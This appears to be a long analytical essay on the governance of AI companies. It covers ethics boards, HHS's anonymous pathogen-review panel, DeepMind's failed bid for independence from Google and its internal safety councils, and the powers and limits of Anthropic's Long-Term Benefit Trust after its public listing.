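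Named members can also put pressure on a company. The police-equipment company Axon had an ethics board whose members were public. In June 2022 nine of them, a clear majority, resigned after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* counts this among the failures of such boards, and the board did effectively cease to exist. But the resignations made news around the world, and Axon paused the project. If the members had been anonymous, Axon could have replaced them without telling anyone.

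Anonymity doesn't hide members from the company, which is the biggest weakness of the argument from pressure. Google and DeepMind knew who was on the Ethics Board. They could flatter the members, pay them or decline to reappoint them, and they had far more money at stake than any activist. Hiding the names keeps away critics who want more caution, but not the people at the company who want to release the product.

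### A panel that really was secret

Most committees in this debate have known members. A rare exception is a panel at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It reviews funding for experiments that could make a virus or other pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. HHS set up the current system in December 2017 and has not published the reviewers' names. Like a board over AGI, the panel deals with rare experiments, very large risks and information that could be dangerous if misused.

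HHS cited members' safety, a reason DeepMind never gave. It eventually shared some of the names with House Republicans, but only in confidence "because of personal security concerns", according to a letter quoted in The Federalist's *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open chair says* (2022). The Federalist is a partisan conservative outlet, but the concern is believable. Anthony Fauci, then the best-known official in this field, had needed a security detail since 2020. Someone who reviews virus experiments during a bitter argument about the origins of Covid-19 could reasonably want to stay anonymous, and a member of a board that could stop AGI might one day want the same.

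Fauci and Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had both agreed in July 2021 to share the names. Collins called this the kind of transparency the public expects. The names hadn't arrived by September, when Comer and Jordan (2021), in *Letter to HHS Re. P3 Membership*, gave the department two weeks to provide them. Secrecy therefore failed to keep the panel out of politics, because it gave two senior Republicans something to campaign about.

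The biosecurity researchers Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) argue in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* that the government should name the members of the panel that reviews research on potential pandemic pathogens. The government's rules list the kinds of expertise the panel should have, including ethics, law, biosafety and public health, but outsiders can't check whether it has them without the names. Inglesby and Lipsitch also want most of the experts to come from outside the funding agency and its sister agencies, because an agency's employees are poorly placed to judge research that it wants to fund. NIH already publishes the names of the people who review ordinary grants, where a mistake wastes money, and they argue that research that might start a pandemic calls for more openness. They would let the government withhold experimental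 details that would help a scientist's competitors, provided the public could still follow the decision.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, came to a similar view in 2023. It couldn't tell whether the reviewers had all the technical expertise they needed, because so little was known about them, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. GAO recommended that HHS share non-sensitive information about the reviewers' composition and expertise. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). A few people outside the process did know who the reviewers were, including the government's biosecurity advisory board and some members of Congress, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are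 vague and secretive, advisers say* by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research.

None of this shows that the panel made bad decisions. By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects to it. Three went ahead after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and HHS did not fund the fourth. The panel seems to have reviewed the projects seriously, and its record shows that a body can keep its members' names secret and still publish some of its results. But HHS announced the panel's approval of two bird flu projects only after Science magazine had reported it. HHS didn't release the risk assessments, according to the Science report quoted in the University of Wisconsin's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

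NIH has since become more open about the local committees that check biological safety at universities and other institutions. It now posts their membership lists, and since June 2025 it has expected the institutions it funds to publish the minutes. Most of these committees handle less frightening work than the federal panel does and attract much less attention, so their members probably face less danger. Still, NIH's change suggests that publishing names can be the default, with an exception for members with good reason to fear for their safety.

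DeepMind disclosed less than HHS. It didn't publish any decisions, say what expertise the rules required, or confirm that the board had met. Its spokesperson spoke of bringing in independent experts from outside AI, while Hodson's source said the founders were members. Both can be true, but outsiders couldn't tell whether any such experts had been appointed or, if so, whether they had any real power to oppose the founders.

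### Five members and a vote

A small calculation shows how much hidden conflicts of interest could matter. Suppose a five-member board decides by majority whether to release or halt a new model. If each member judges correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, so the board does better than any of its members.

Now suppose that two of the five members have a financial interest in the company and always vote to release. The board then halts a dangerous model only if all three other members vote to halt it. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The board would release roughly two out of three dangerous models, even though most of its members were honest and fairly competent.

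| Board | Chance of halting a dangerous model | Chance of releasing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent members | 84% | 84% |
| Four independent, one who always votes to release | 65% | 92% |
| Three independent, two who always vote to release | 34% | 97% |
| Three independent members only | 78% | 78% |

Publishing the members' names helps in practice only if someone checks them and can act on a conflict. If someone notices the two conflicted members and they step aside, the remaining three would halt a dangerous model 78% of the time. The figure would stay at 34% if nobody checked the names.

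The board's record might not reveal the problem either. If only one model in ten is dangerous, the board with two conflicted members makes the right decision about 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the independent board. The conflicted board looks better because it almost never holds up a safe model. Outsiders who judged the boards on their overall records would prefer it until a dangerous model was released.

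The example is simplified. Real members don't make independent mistakes, especially if they all learned about AI from the same company's presentations, so a real board would probably do worse than 84%. People with a financial interest don't always vote the same way. The table also doesn't account for good candidates who might refuse to serve if their names were published.

Now suppose that publicity scares off the best experts, and their replacements are right only 60% of the time. Five independent members of that quality would halt a dangerous model 68% of the time, compared with 84% for a hidden board with no conflicted members and 34% for one with two. On these numbers, and assuming that disclosure keeps conflicted people off the board, secrecy is the better choice if the chance that a hidden board has two conflicted members is below about 31%.

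Reasonable people could disagree about whether a given company is above or below that line. The best public information about the Ethics Board comes from Hodson's anonymous source, who said three founders were on it. The board's total size is unknown. The founders were more worried about AGI than most people in the industry and might well have voted to stop a dangerous system, but they also had their careers and a great deal of money at stake in building AGI.

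## Why did DeepMind fail to get an independent board, and who oversees its work now?

DeepMind's founders wanted more than the Ethics Board, so in 2015 they began secret talks with Google, code-named Project Mario, about making DeepMind as a whole more independent. The talks lasted about six years and produced several plans, none of which took effect. Most of the detail comes from journalists who spoke to people involved. Neither company has published the proposals, so outsiders know the outline of each plan much better than its terms.

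The founders asked at a good time, because Google was reorganising in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, with some of its more speculative businesses as separate subsidiaries. DeepMind, a research laboratory in London, could reasonably hope to become one of them, with its own board.

### Nine seats

One proposal was a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either company would need the votes of two independents to reach a majority of five. Neither would control the board unless it also chose two of the independents.

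The design is therefore quite sensitive to who picks the independent members. Suppose the two companies disagree, and each independent member with no prior loyalty is equally likely to side with either company.

| Situation | Votes Alphabet can count on | Independents it still needs | Chance that Alphabet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three independents are neutral | 3 | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| Alphabet has chosen one loyal independent | 4 | 1 of 2 | 75% |
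| One DeepMind member sides with Alphabet | 4 | 1 of 3 | 87.5% |
| Alphabet has chosen two loyal independents | 5 | none | 100% |

Alphabet gains more from winning over one of DeepMind's own members than from choosing one independent, because winning over a member also takes a vote away from DeepMind. This is plausible, since DeepMind's members would probably have been senior employees paid by Alphabet. The vote can also tie if one neutral independent misses the meeting. The other two will split half the time, making the vote four to four, and the tie-breaking rule would then decide the matter.

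The bigger limitation is that the independent members would have mattered only when the two companies disagreed. If DeepMind and Alphabet both wanted to release a model, which isn't unlikely since both would gain from a successful product, their six votes would have outnumbered the other three. The 3-3-3 board would have protected each company from the other but done little to protect the public from a mistake they made together.

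A board of this kind also has the same weakness as DeepMind's contract with Google. Alphabet was the sole shareholder and could dismiss the directors, so the nine members could outvote Alphabet and then lose their seats, unless DeepMind changed who owned it.

### A company without shareholders

Under the founders' most ambitious plan, DeepMind would have become a "global interest company" with no shareholders. British law has no such type of company. The name resembles that of the community interest company, a form for social enterprises that locks their assets to a public purpose and has its own regulator.

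British law lets people form a company without shares, and charities often use one kind, the company limited by guarantee, which has members in place of shareholders. But the members can usually dismiss the directors, just as shareholders can, so someone still has to decide who the members are. If the directors are the only members, they choose their own successors and nobody outside the company can remove them. Removing the shareholders would have solved the founders' problem with Google, but the people in charge would have answered to no one, as in Altman's five-person plan for OpenAI.

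The new company would also need money, and Reid Hoffman, who had been at the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion. This is a little surprising, because Hassabis was reportedly resentful over that meeting and Hoffman had been an early backer of OpenAI. Hassabis may have forgiven him, or there may have been few other people who could offer that much.

Hoffman's pledge was a huge sum for one person, but it would have covered only about a year and a half of DeepMind's losses at the 2019 rate. DeepMind lost £477 million that year, or around $660 million, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The founders could still use the pledge to show Google that they had another backer.

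A term sheet from 2018 included a much larger sum, $15 billion of funding from Google. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the lawyers write the contract, and most of its terms usually aren't binding. The $15 billion would have covered DeepMind's losses for more than 22 years at the 2019 rate, but only until around the end of 2026 if losses had kept growing by about 30% a year, as they did between 2017 and 2019. This is a rough projection, and the cost of training large models might have used up the money sooner.

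So even the generous version would have made DeepMind independent only for a limited time. It would then have had to ask for more money, most likely from Google, just as its systems were becoming most powerful. Because the funder could have refused, it would have had a great deal of influence over DeepMind even without a vote on the board.

### Why Google said no

DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal the following month. People familiar with the plans told Olson that the founders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

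Sundar Pichai had run Google since 2015 and became Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, so the decision was ultimately his. Taken literally, past spending wasn't a very good reason to refuse, because refusing wouldn't get the money back and what mattered was DeepMind's future value. But Pichai had been calling Google an "AI-first" company for years, and the plan would have had him pay for some of the world's best AI researchers while giving up the right to direct them, which was an excellent reason to refuse. Alphabet's shareholders would have wanted to know what they were getting for $15 billion.

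The refusal soon looked wise from Google's point of view. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared an emergency, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain to build the Gemini models. If Pichai had agreed to the global interest company, he would have had to negotiate with DeepMind for help that he could now order.

The founders had also spent years negotiating with people who might not stay to keep a deal, and they had lost some of their allies. Hodson described Larry Page as a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, but Page stepped down when Pichai took over Alphabet. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for an ethics board in 2014, moved from DeepMind to a job at Google around the same time.

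DeepMind's statement confirms that it held talks about its structure, but not the more radical plans, which are known only from what participants told journalists. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. The statement doesn't mention a nonprofit, and a company without shareholders would hardly have been within the Alphabet group.

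### The panel that could publish but not decide

During the talks, DeepMind had one outside body that worked in public, an Independent Review Panel that Suleyman had set up for DeepMind Health. This division built Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The panel's named, unpaid members published annual reports in 2017 and 2018, which DeepMind paid for. In the second, they warned that the company might gain too much monopoly power in health care and urged it to be clear about how it planned to make money.

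But the panel couldn't make DeepMind do anything. Mike Bracken, a member who had run the British government's digital service, resigned in December 2017. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give the members the powers and accountability of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind told Hodson it didn't recall this.

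Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel, disagreed with Bracken, arguing that it offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected because its members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. Huppert has a point, since a non-executive director can vote but has to keep most of what they learn confidential. If Bracken had got his way, the panel might have lost its freedom to publish in exchange for a few votes on a board that Google could replace.

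Still, the panel's fate suggests that Bracken was right about the most important point. Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, objected to the panel. In November 2018, five months after the warning about monopoly power, Google announced that it was taking over the health division, and the panel closed. Its members could comment on the decision but not vote on it. In the same year as the $15 billion term sheet, then, Google was discussing independence for DeepMind as a whole while absorbing the part of it with the most independent oversight.

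A better panel would probably have kept the right to publish and also had the power to stop the service from changing hands. A contract with the hospitals could have provided that power by requiring the panel's consent to any transfer. The hospitals were outside Google's control and had their own reasons to enforce such a term. DeepMind's AGI research had no equivalent customer, which is one reason the research was harder to protect.

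### "When it came to the crunch"

Hassabis eventually gave up on formal structures in favour of earning the trust of Google's leaders. A board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He made the argument briefly, but it seems to depend on four claims:

1. The most important decision about AGI will come in a crisis, with little time to think.
2. A board would probably get that decision wrong.
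3. Someone whom Google's leaders trust would have a better chance of getting them to make the right one.
4. Fighting for a board gets in the way of building that trust.

The claim about a crisis is plausible, because AI companies have started to warn that their systems may soon help build their own successors, which could leave very little time to react. But it is incomplete, because many decisions about AI take months. Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 and still hadn't done so by August. A board could have met several times during the delay. Policies on military use and safety testing also develop slowly, and they determine how well prepared a company is when something goes wrong.

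There is decent evidence that boards make mistakes under pressure. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, and Google's external council of 2019 ended before it met. But neither body was much like the 3-3-3 board that DeepMind asked for and never got. The OpenAI directors faced a revolt by staff and investors, and the Google council had no legal powers.

A board can be useful even if it usually gets the decision wrong. Suppose Google's executives would stop a dangerous model 50% of the time, and a separate board with a veto would stop it only 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and either can block the release, the chance of stopping the model rises to 70%. But if each would also wrongly block 10% of safe models, together they would block 19%. DeepMind's founders were very worried about AGI, and someone that worried should probably accept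 the extra false alarms.

This reply depends on the board adding a second check. But the 3-3-3 board might have replaced Google's executives as the final decision-maker, in which case it would have needed to be better than they were. Hassabis's argument is stronger against that design than against a board with a veto.

The third claim, about personal influence, has some merit. An independent DeepMind would have controlled only its own technology, and its board could not have stopped Google Brain from building large models under Pichai. By staying, Hassabis became head of the merged laboratory in 2023 and ran the development of Google's main AI models for more than three years, a role that no version of Project Mario would have given him.

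But this kind of influence is very hard to observe. In 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the new principles. Outsiders can't tell whether he changed his mind or lost an argument and went along with the result. A board would at least have held a vote on the change.

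An executive who relies on his colleagues' trust also has an incentive to put off intervening. He earns that trust largely by being helpful, which at Google means delivering good products on time. After years of building it up, he might find that he could use it only once, by stopping the product his colleagues cared about most. People in that position tend to wait for a more serious problem before acting.

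On the fourth claim, the long negotiation may well have made Google suspicious of DeepMind. But formal power can make a trusted adviser more effective, because colleagues listen more carefully to someone who could say no. Hassabis could also have asked for less than full independence, such as a right to be told about dangerous results or to publish a disagreement. Either would have cost Google far less than $15 billion.

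### The move from chief executive to chair

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to run the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). He told staff they had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

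In the new role, Hassabis will work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Hassabis wrote that he wanted to "help influence what is to come". Until that week he led the people building Gemini and presumably had the authority to halt their work.

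This does not prove that Google pushed Hassabis aside. He wrote that the decision was his own, and a chief executive has to spend a lot of time on matters unrelated to AGI. If Pichai will make the crucial decision, the person who talks to him about AGI all day may have more influence over it than the person managing release dates. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and disputed that power was moving to California.

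Three DeepMind engineers said that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. These are anonymous opinions from a very large organisation, but they fit the public facts fairly well. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports a commercial explanation from Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company. He thought Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other lines of research.

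Whatever the reason, the change shows the main weakness of relying on personal influence, which is that it's hard to pass on. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years and may care about safety as much as Hassabis does, but he has to build his own relationship with Pichai, who is also his boss. Pichai could install a successor with a memo. If DeepMind had had a 3-3-3 board with the usual power to appoint the chief executive, Alphabet would have needed at least two votes from outside its own group.

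Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team with much less influence than Hassabis, had already tried persuasion and failed. He spent months arguing internally against a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and he tried to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as an ally. He resigned over the deal in June 2026. Dean left Google on the day Hassabis changed jobs, so even if Turner had won him over, Dean's support might not have helped much for long.

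### The councils inside Google DeepMind

When Project Mario ended, Google gave oversight of DeepMind's future work to its Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) doesn't mention this council in its description of the company's governance forums, and it isn't clear whether the council still meets.

Google DeepMind has two internal councils. Shane Legg, the third founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* both name these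 leaders but no other members.

| Body | Named leaders | Other members | Published role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Not named | Recommends safety measures |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Not named | Reviews projects and advises teams |
| Launch Review forum | None | Not named | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | None | Google managers and Alphabet directors, not named | Makes recommendations to Alphabet's board and management |

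Outsiders know more about the councils than they did about the Ethics Board, including who runs them and roughly what they do. But all three leaders the company named were Google DeepMind executives at the time, and Google hasn't announced any independent members. The councils lack the independent seats that the 3-3-3 proposal included alongside those for DeepMind and Alphabet.

The Responsibility and Safety Council also applies principles it doesn't control. In January 2025 it could have objected to a weapons project because Google's principles ruled out such work. After Google changed the principles a month later, the council might have approved the same project.

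Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, such as giving significant help with a biological attack. Under the February 2025 version, developers had to write a safety case, an argument that they had reduced the risk far enough. The model could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the argument adequate. If the available safeguards weren't good enough, the company might pause deployment or further development. The framework listed both councils among the bodies that might approve the plan for handling a risky model, so their role could go beyond advice, but it didn't specify which body would decide in a given case.

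That September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. This was sensible because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, and a body that reviews only public launches would miss that danger.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added detail on risks but not much on authority. Governance takes up about one page, according to the table of contents. A member of the research group GovAI reviewed the framework in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and thought it was an improvement overall, with earlier warnings and stronger security. But the reviewer found that it didn't specify who could block a deployment, how staff should escalate a concern, or what would happen if internal teams disagreed. The framework provides for outside experts "as needed",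 but doesn't specify when Google would need them.

The Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve releases, but outsiders can't tell whether Legg could stop a launch that Kavukcuoglu wanted, or whether he would have to persuade Pichai. Google may have clear internal rules on this, and a company can have a good reason not to publish every step of its decision-making.

The councils may also be losing some of their support within the laboratory. In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. The move could help in one way, because a team outside DeepMind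 doesn't answer to the people whose models it criticises, but a lobbying department has its own reasons to prefer favourable findings. If King moved with the team, one of the Responsibility and Safety Council's two leaders now works outside the laboratory the council reviews.

In May 2026, DeepMind employees in London who were trying to form a union revived the call for independent ethics oversight. They also asked for the right to refuse work on moral grounds and the return of the weapons pledge (Fortune (2026)). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks instead (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). The union could negotiate better than the founders did, because its members can act together without giving up their jobs and British law gives them a route to compulsory recognition. But the law on recognition mainly covers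 pay, hours and holidays, so even a recognised union would have to persuade Google to discuss an ethics board.

Legg launched another body, the DeepMind Institute, in September 2026, but it has no oversight role. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* describes its purpose as broadening public discussion of AGI, and its first essays covered AI safety, economic policy and a "new utopianism".

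There is still no public information about what happened to the original Ethics Board. The Wall Street Journal's 2021 account of the failed talks didn't give its status, and Google DeepMind's responsibility page doesn't list it among the company's councils. Google may have closed it years ago. Or the contract may still stand, and Hassabis and Legg may still sit on a board with a legal claim to control DeepMind's AGI. In that case, Hassabis could rely on that claim as well as his personal influence.

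## How does Anthropic's trust control its board, and what is known about the trust?

Nobody outside Google can read DeepMind's contract, but Anthropic has had to make its own arrangement public. Its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is built into its share structure, which American companies must describe before they sell stock to the public. The trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised more than $107 billion, including a private placement, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing changed who can overrule the trustees, which largely determines how much control they have.

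### A trust without beneficiaries

Most private trusts exist for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees don't manage the money for them. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, in which the trustees serve a stated purpose instead. Anthropic's trust is one of these, and it shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its trustees must also consider the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects.

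Humanity can't take a trustee to court, so the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft these rules as the company's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The company can sue the people who are supposed to keep it in check, which is a little strange. This probably matters less in practice than it seems to, because a lawsuit would have to show that the trustees had broken the terms of the trust, and electing a director whom investors disliked wouldn't be enough. The bigger gap is that someone who thinks the trustees are doing too little about safety can't go to court unless they also own a large stake in Anthropic.

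The idea for the trust dates to Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. When its Series C funding round closed, it created the Class T stock and gave it to the trust. The five voting trustees make the important decisions, while a Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee only to keep the trust under Delaware law.

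### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but don't need their approval.

The short terms are meant to make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. They let the other trustees replace a negligent member within a year, but also one who asks too many awkward questions. The company's executives can give their opinion of candidates, which probably influences the trustees' choices at least sometimes.

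The first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Shah was still the chair in October 2026. By then the trust also included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*).

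Trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when it announced Bernanke's appointment in July. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. At the offering price, a trustee who owned 0.01% of Anthropic would have had a stake of about $150 million whose value depended on the next model. A fee could also affect a trustee's independence, especially when terms last only a year, but neither Anthropic's original announcement nor the lawyers' article mentions trustees' pay.

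### A majority with an empty seat

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The board later grew to seven seats.

By the autumn of 2026 the trust had the right to fill a majority of the board's seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood on 7 October. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

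The trust therefore controlled four of the seven seats but had elected only three of the six sitting directors. If those three had voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie under the certificate of incorporation. If the trust had filled its fourth seat, its directors would have had a majority.

The trustees could easily fix this by filling the seat whenever they found someone suitable. Directors also don't usually vote in blocs, but an oversight body exists for the unusual occasion when they might. A majority of one disappears if one of its members resigns, falls ill or changes their mind.

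It is also somewhat unclear how much control the majority will give the trust after the listing. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calls one of these seats "trickier" than the others. The board has seven seats, so a limit on one of the trust's four could leave it without a dependable majority.

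### What the trustees can't decide

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or veto the release of a model, and they don't write the company's safety policy. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus gives the trust a role in appointments and advice and leaves strategy to the board. CNA reports that the trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, a finding the company made itself.

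This is consistent with the original plan. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to make sure that the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, or protect them against theft by foreign governments, rather than be first to market.

The trustees have fairly good access to information. An agreement with the company lets them ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but the company is the first to decide whether one applies. If the trustees thought it was hiding something, their best remedy would probably be to complain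 to the directors they had elected.

Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think the safety tests are inadequate. They first have to agree among themselves, then persuade their directors, who need a majority of the board to order the chief executive to wait. If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove them, but they must find replacements willing to join the board of a $1.5 trillion company during a crisis and vote by Friday. That seems unlikely, since the trust had a vacant seat in early October even without a crisis.

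The mechanism is much better suited to slow problems. If a chief executive neglected safety research for two years, the trustees would have time to notice, ask questions and elect tougher directors. Directors who wanted to keep their seats would also have a reason to raise the matter before the trustees did.

The board has its own safety and risk committee, which could respond faster. Its members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee gives them a regular chance to question staff about dangerous models, which may be more useful in a normal month than the power to remove anybody.

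### Five kinds of stock

Just before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a new company, the Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share gives the LLC 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't elect.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
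| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders can't lose this majority by selling shares or by letting the company issue new ones, because the voting weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%. They also personally own about 10% of the company (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)). If all seven voted their own shares the same way as the Founder LLC, they would have roughly 55% of the general vote, or slightly more because Class N stock doesn't count toward it.

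The trust elects the majority of the board and the founders can elect the rest, which leaves outside investors with very little say. In 2023 Anthropic created a director's seat for its newer investors so that the board would represent them directly "into the future", but none of the five classes in the prospectus carries such a seat.

Dual-class stock is common among technology companies, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also finds a precedent at the New York Times, where a family trust holds special shares that elect most of the directors. The arrangements are similar, but unlike Anthropic's trustees, the family has owned the newspaper for more than a century and has its own money in it. Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic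 founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Each founder has one vote in the Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, and Dario Amodei can't do it alone. If the founders fail to reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders, so the public investors would decide. Some LLC decisions need more than a majority.

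The arrangement lasts only while enough founders stay. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, and when it ends Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. With exactly three founders left, two of them could still direct more than half of the company's general vote.

Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A holders will elect the seats that don't belong to the trust. The board will also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that hostile investors can't replace everyone at once. The Standard notes that most large American companies have instead moved towards electing all their directors every year.

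The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some ordinary governance requirements, including the requirement to have an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. The trust is supposed to watch the executives independently, but its power has made it easier for one of them to sit on the committee that deals with governance, though the trust still chooses its own directors.

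### Who could rewrite the trust?

The trust would be of little use if people who disliked its decisions could abolish it. Morley and colleagues describe three routes for making material changes to the trust or its rights.

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
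3. A supermajority of stockholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent.

It made sense for the second route to expire, because once the trustees choose most of the directors, the two groups could otherwise agree to give the trust any powers they liked. After the trust gained its board majority in 2026, it needed the stockholders' agreement to any material change, but a large enough group of stockholders could make changes without the trustees.

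Neither the original announcement nor the lawyers' article gives the percentage of stockholders needed to override the trust, and the certificate of incorporation doesn't settle it either. In the version Anthropic had adopted a few weeks before the October post, loops found no clause that lets stockholders override the trust. One section allows the Class T share to become ordinary common stock, but only if the trust consents and supermajorities of several other classes agree. From this, loops inferred that the power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. The lawyers had earlier described the certificate and the trust agreement as using the same amendment process, so Anthropic may have changed the certificate since, or one of the two accounts may be incomplete.

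The listing changed who the relevant stockholders are. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The founders vote through their Class F share. The employees have Class E stock, which exists only for votes on special matters. How much of it an employee holds depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

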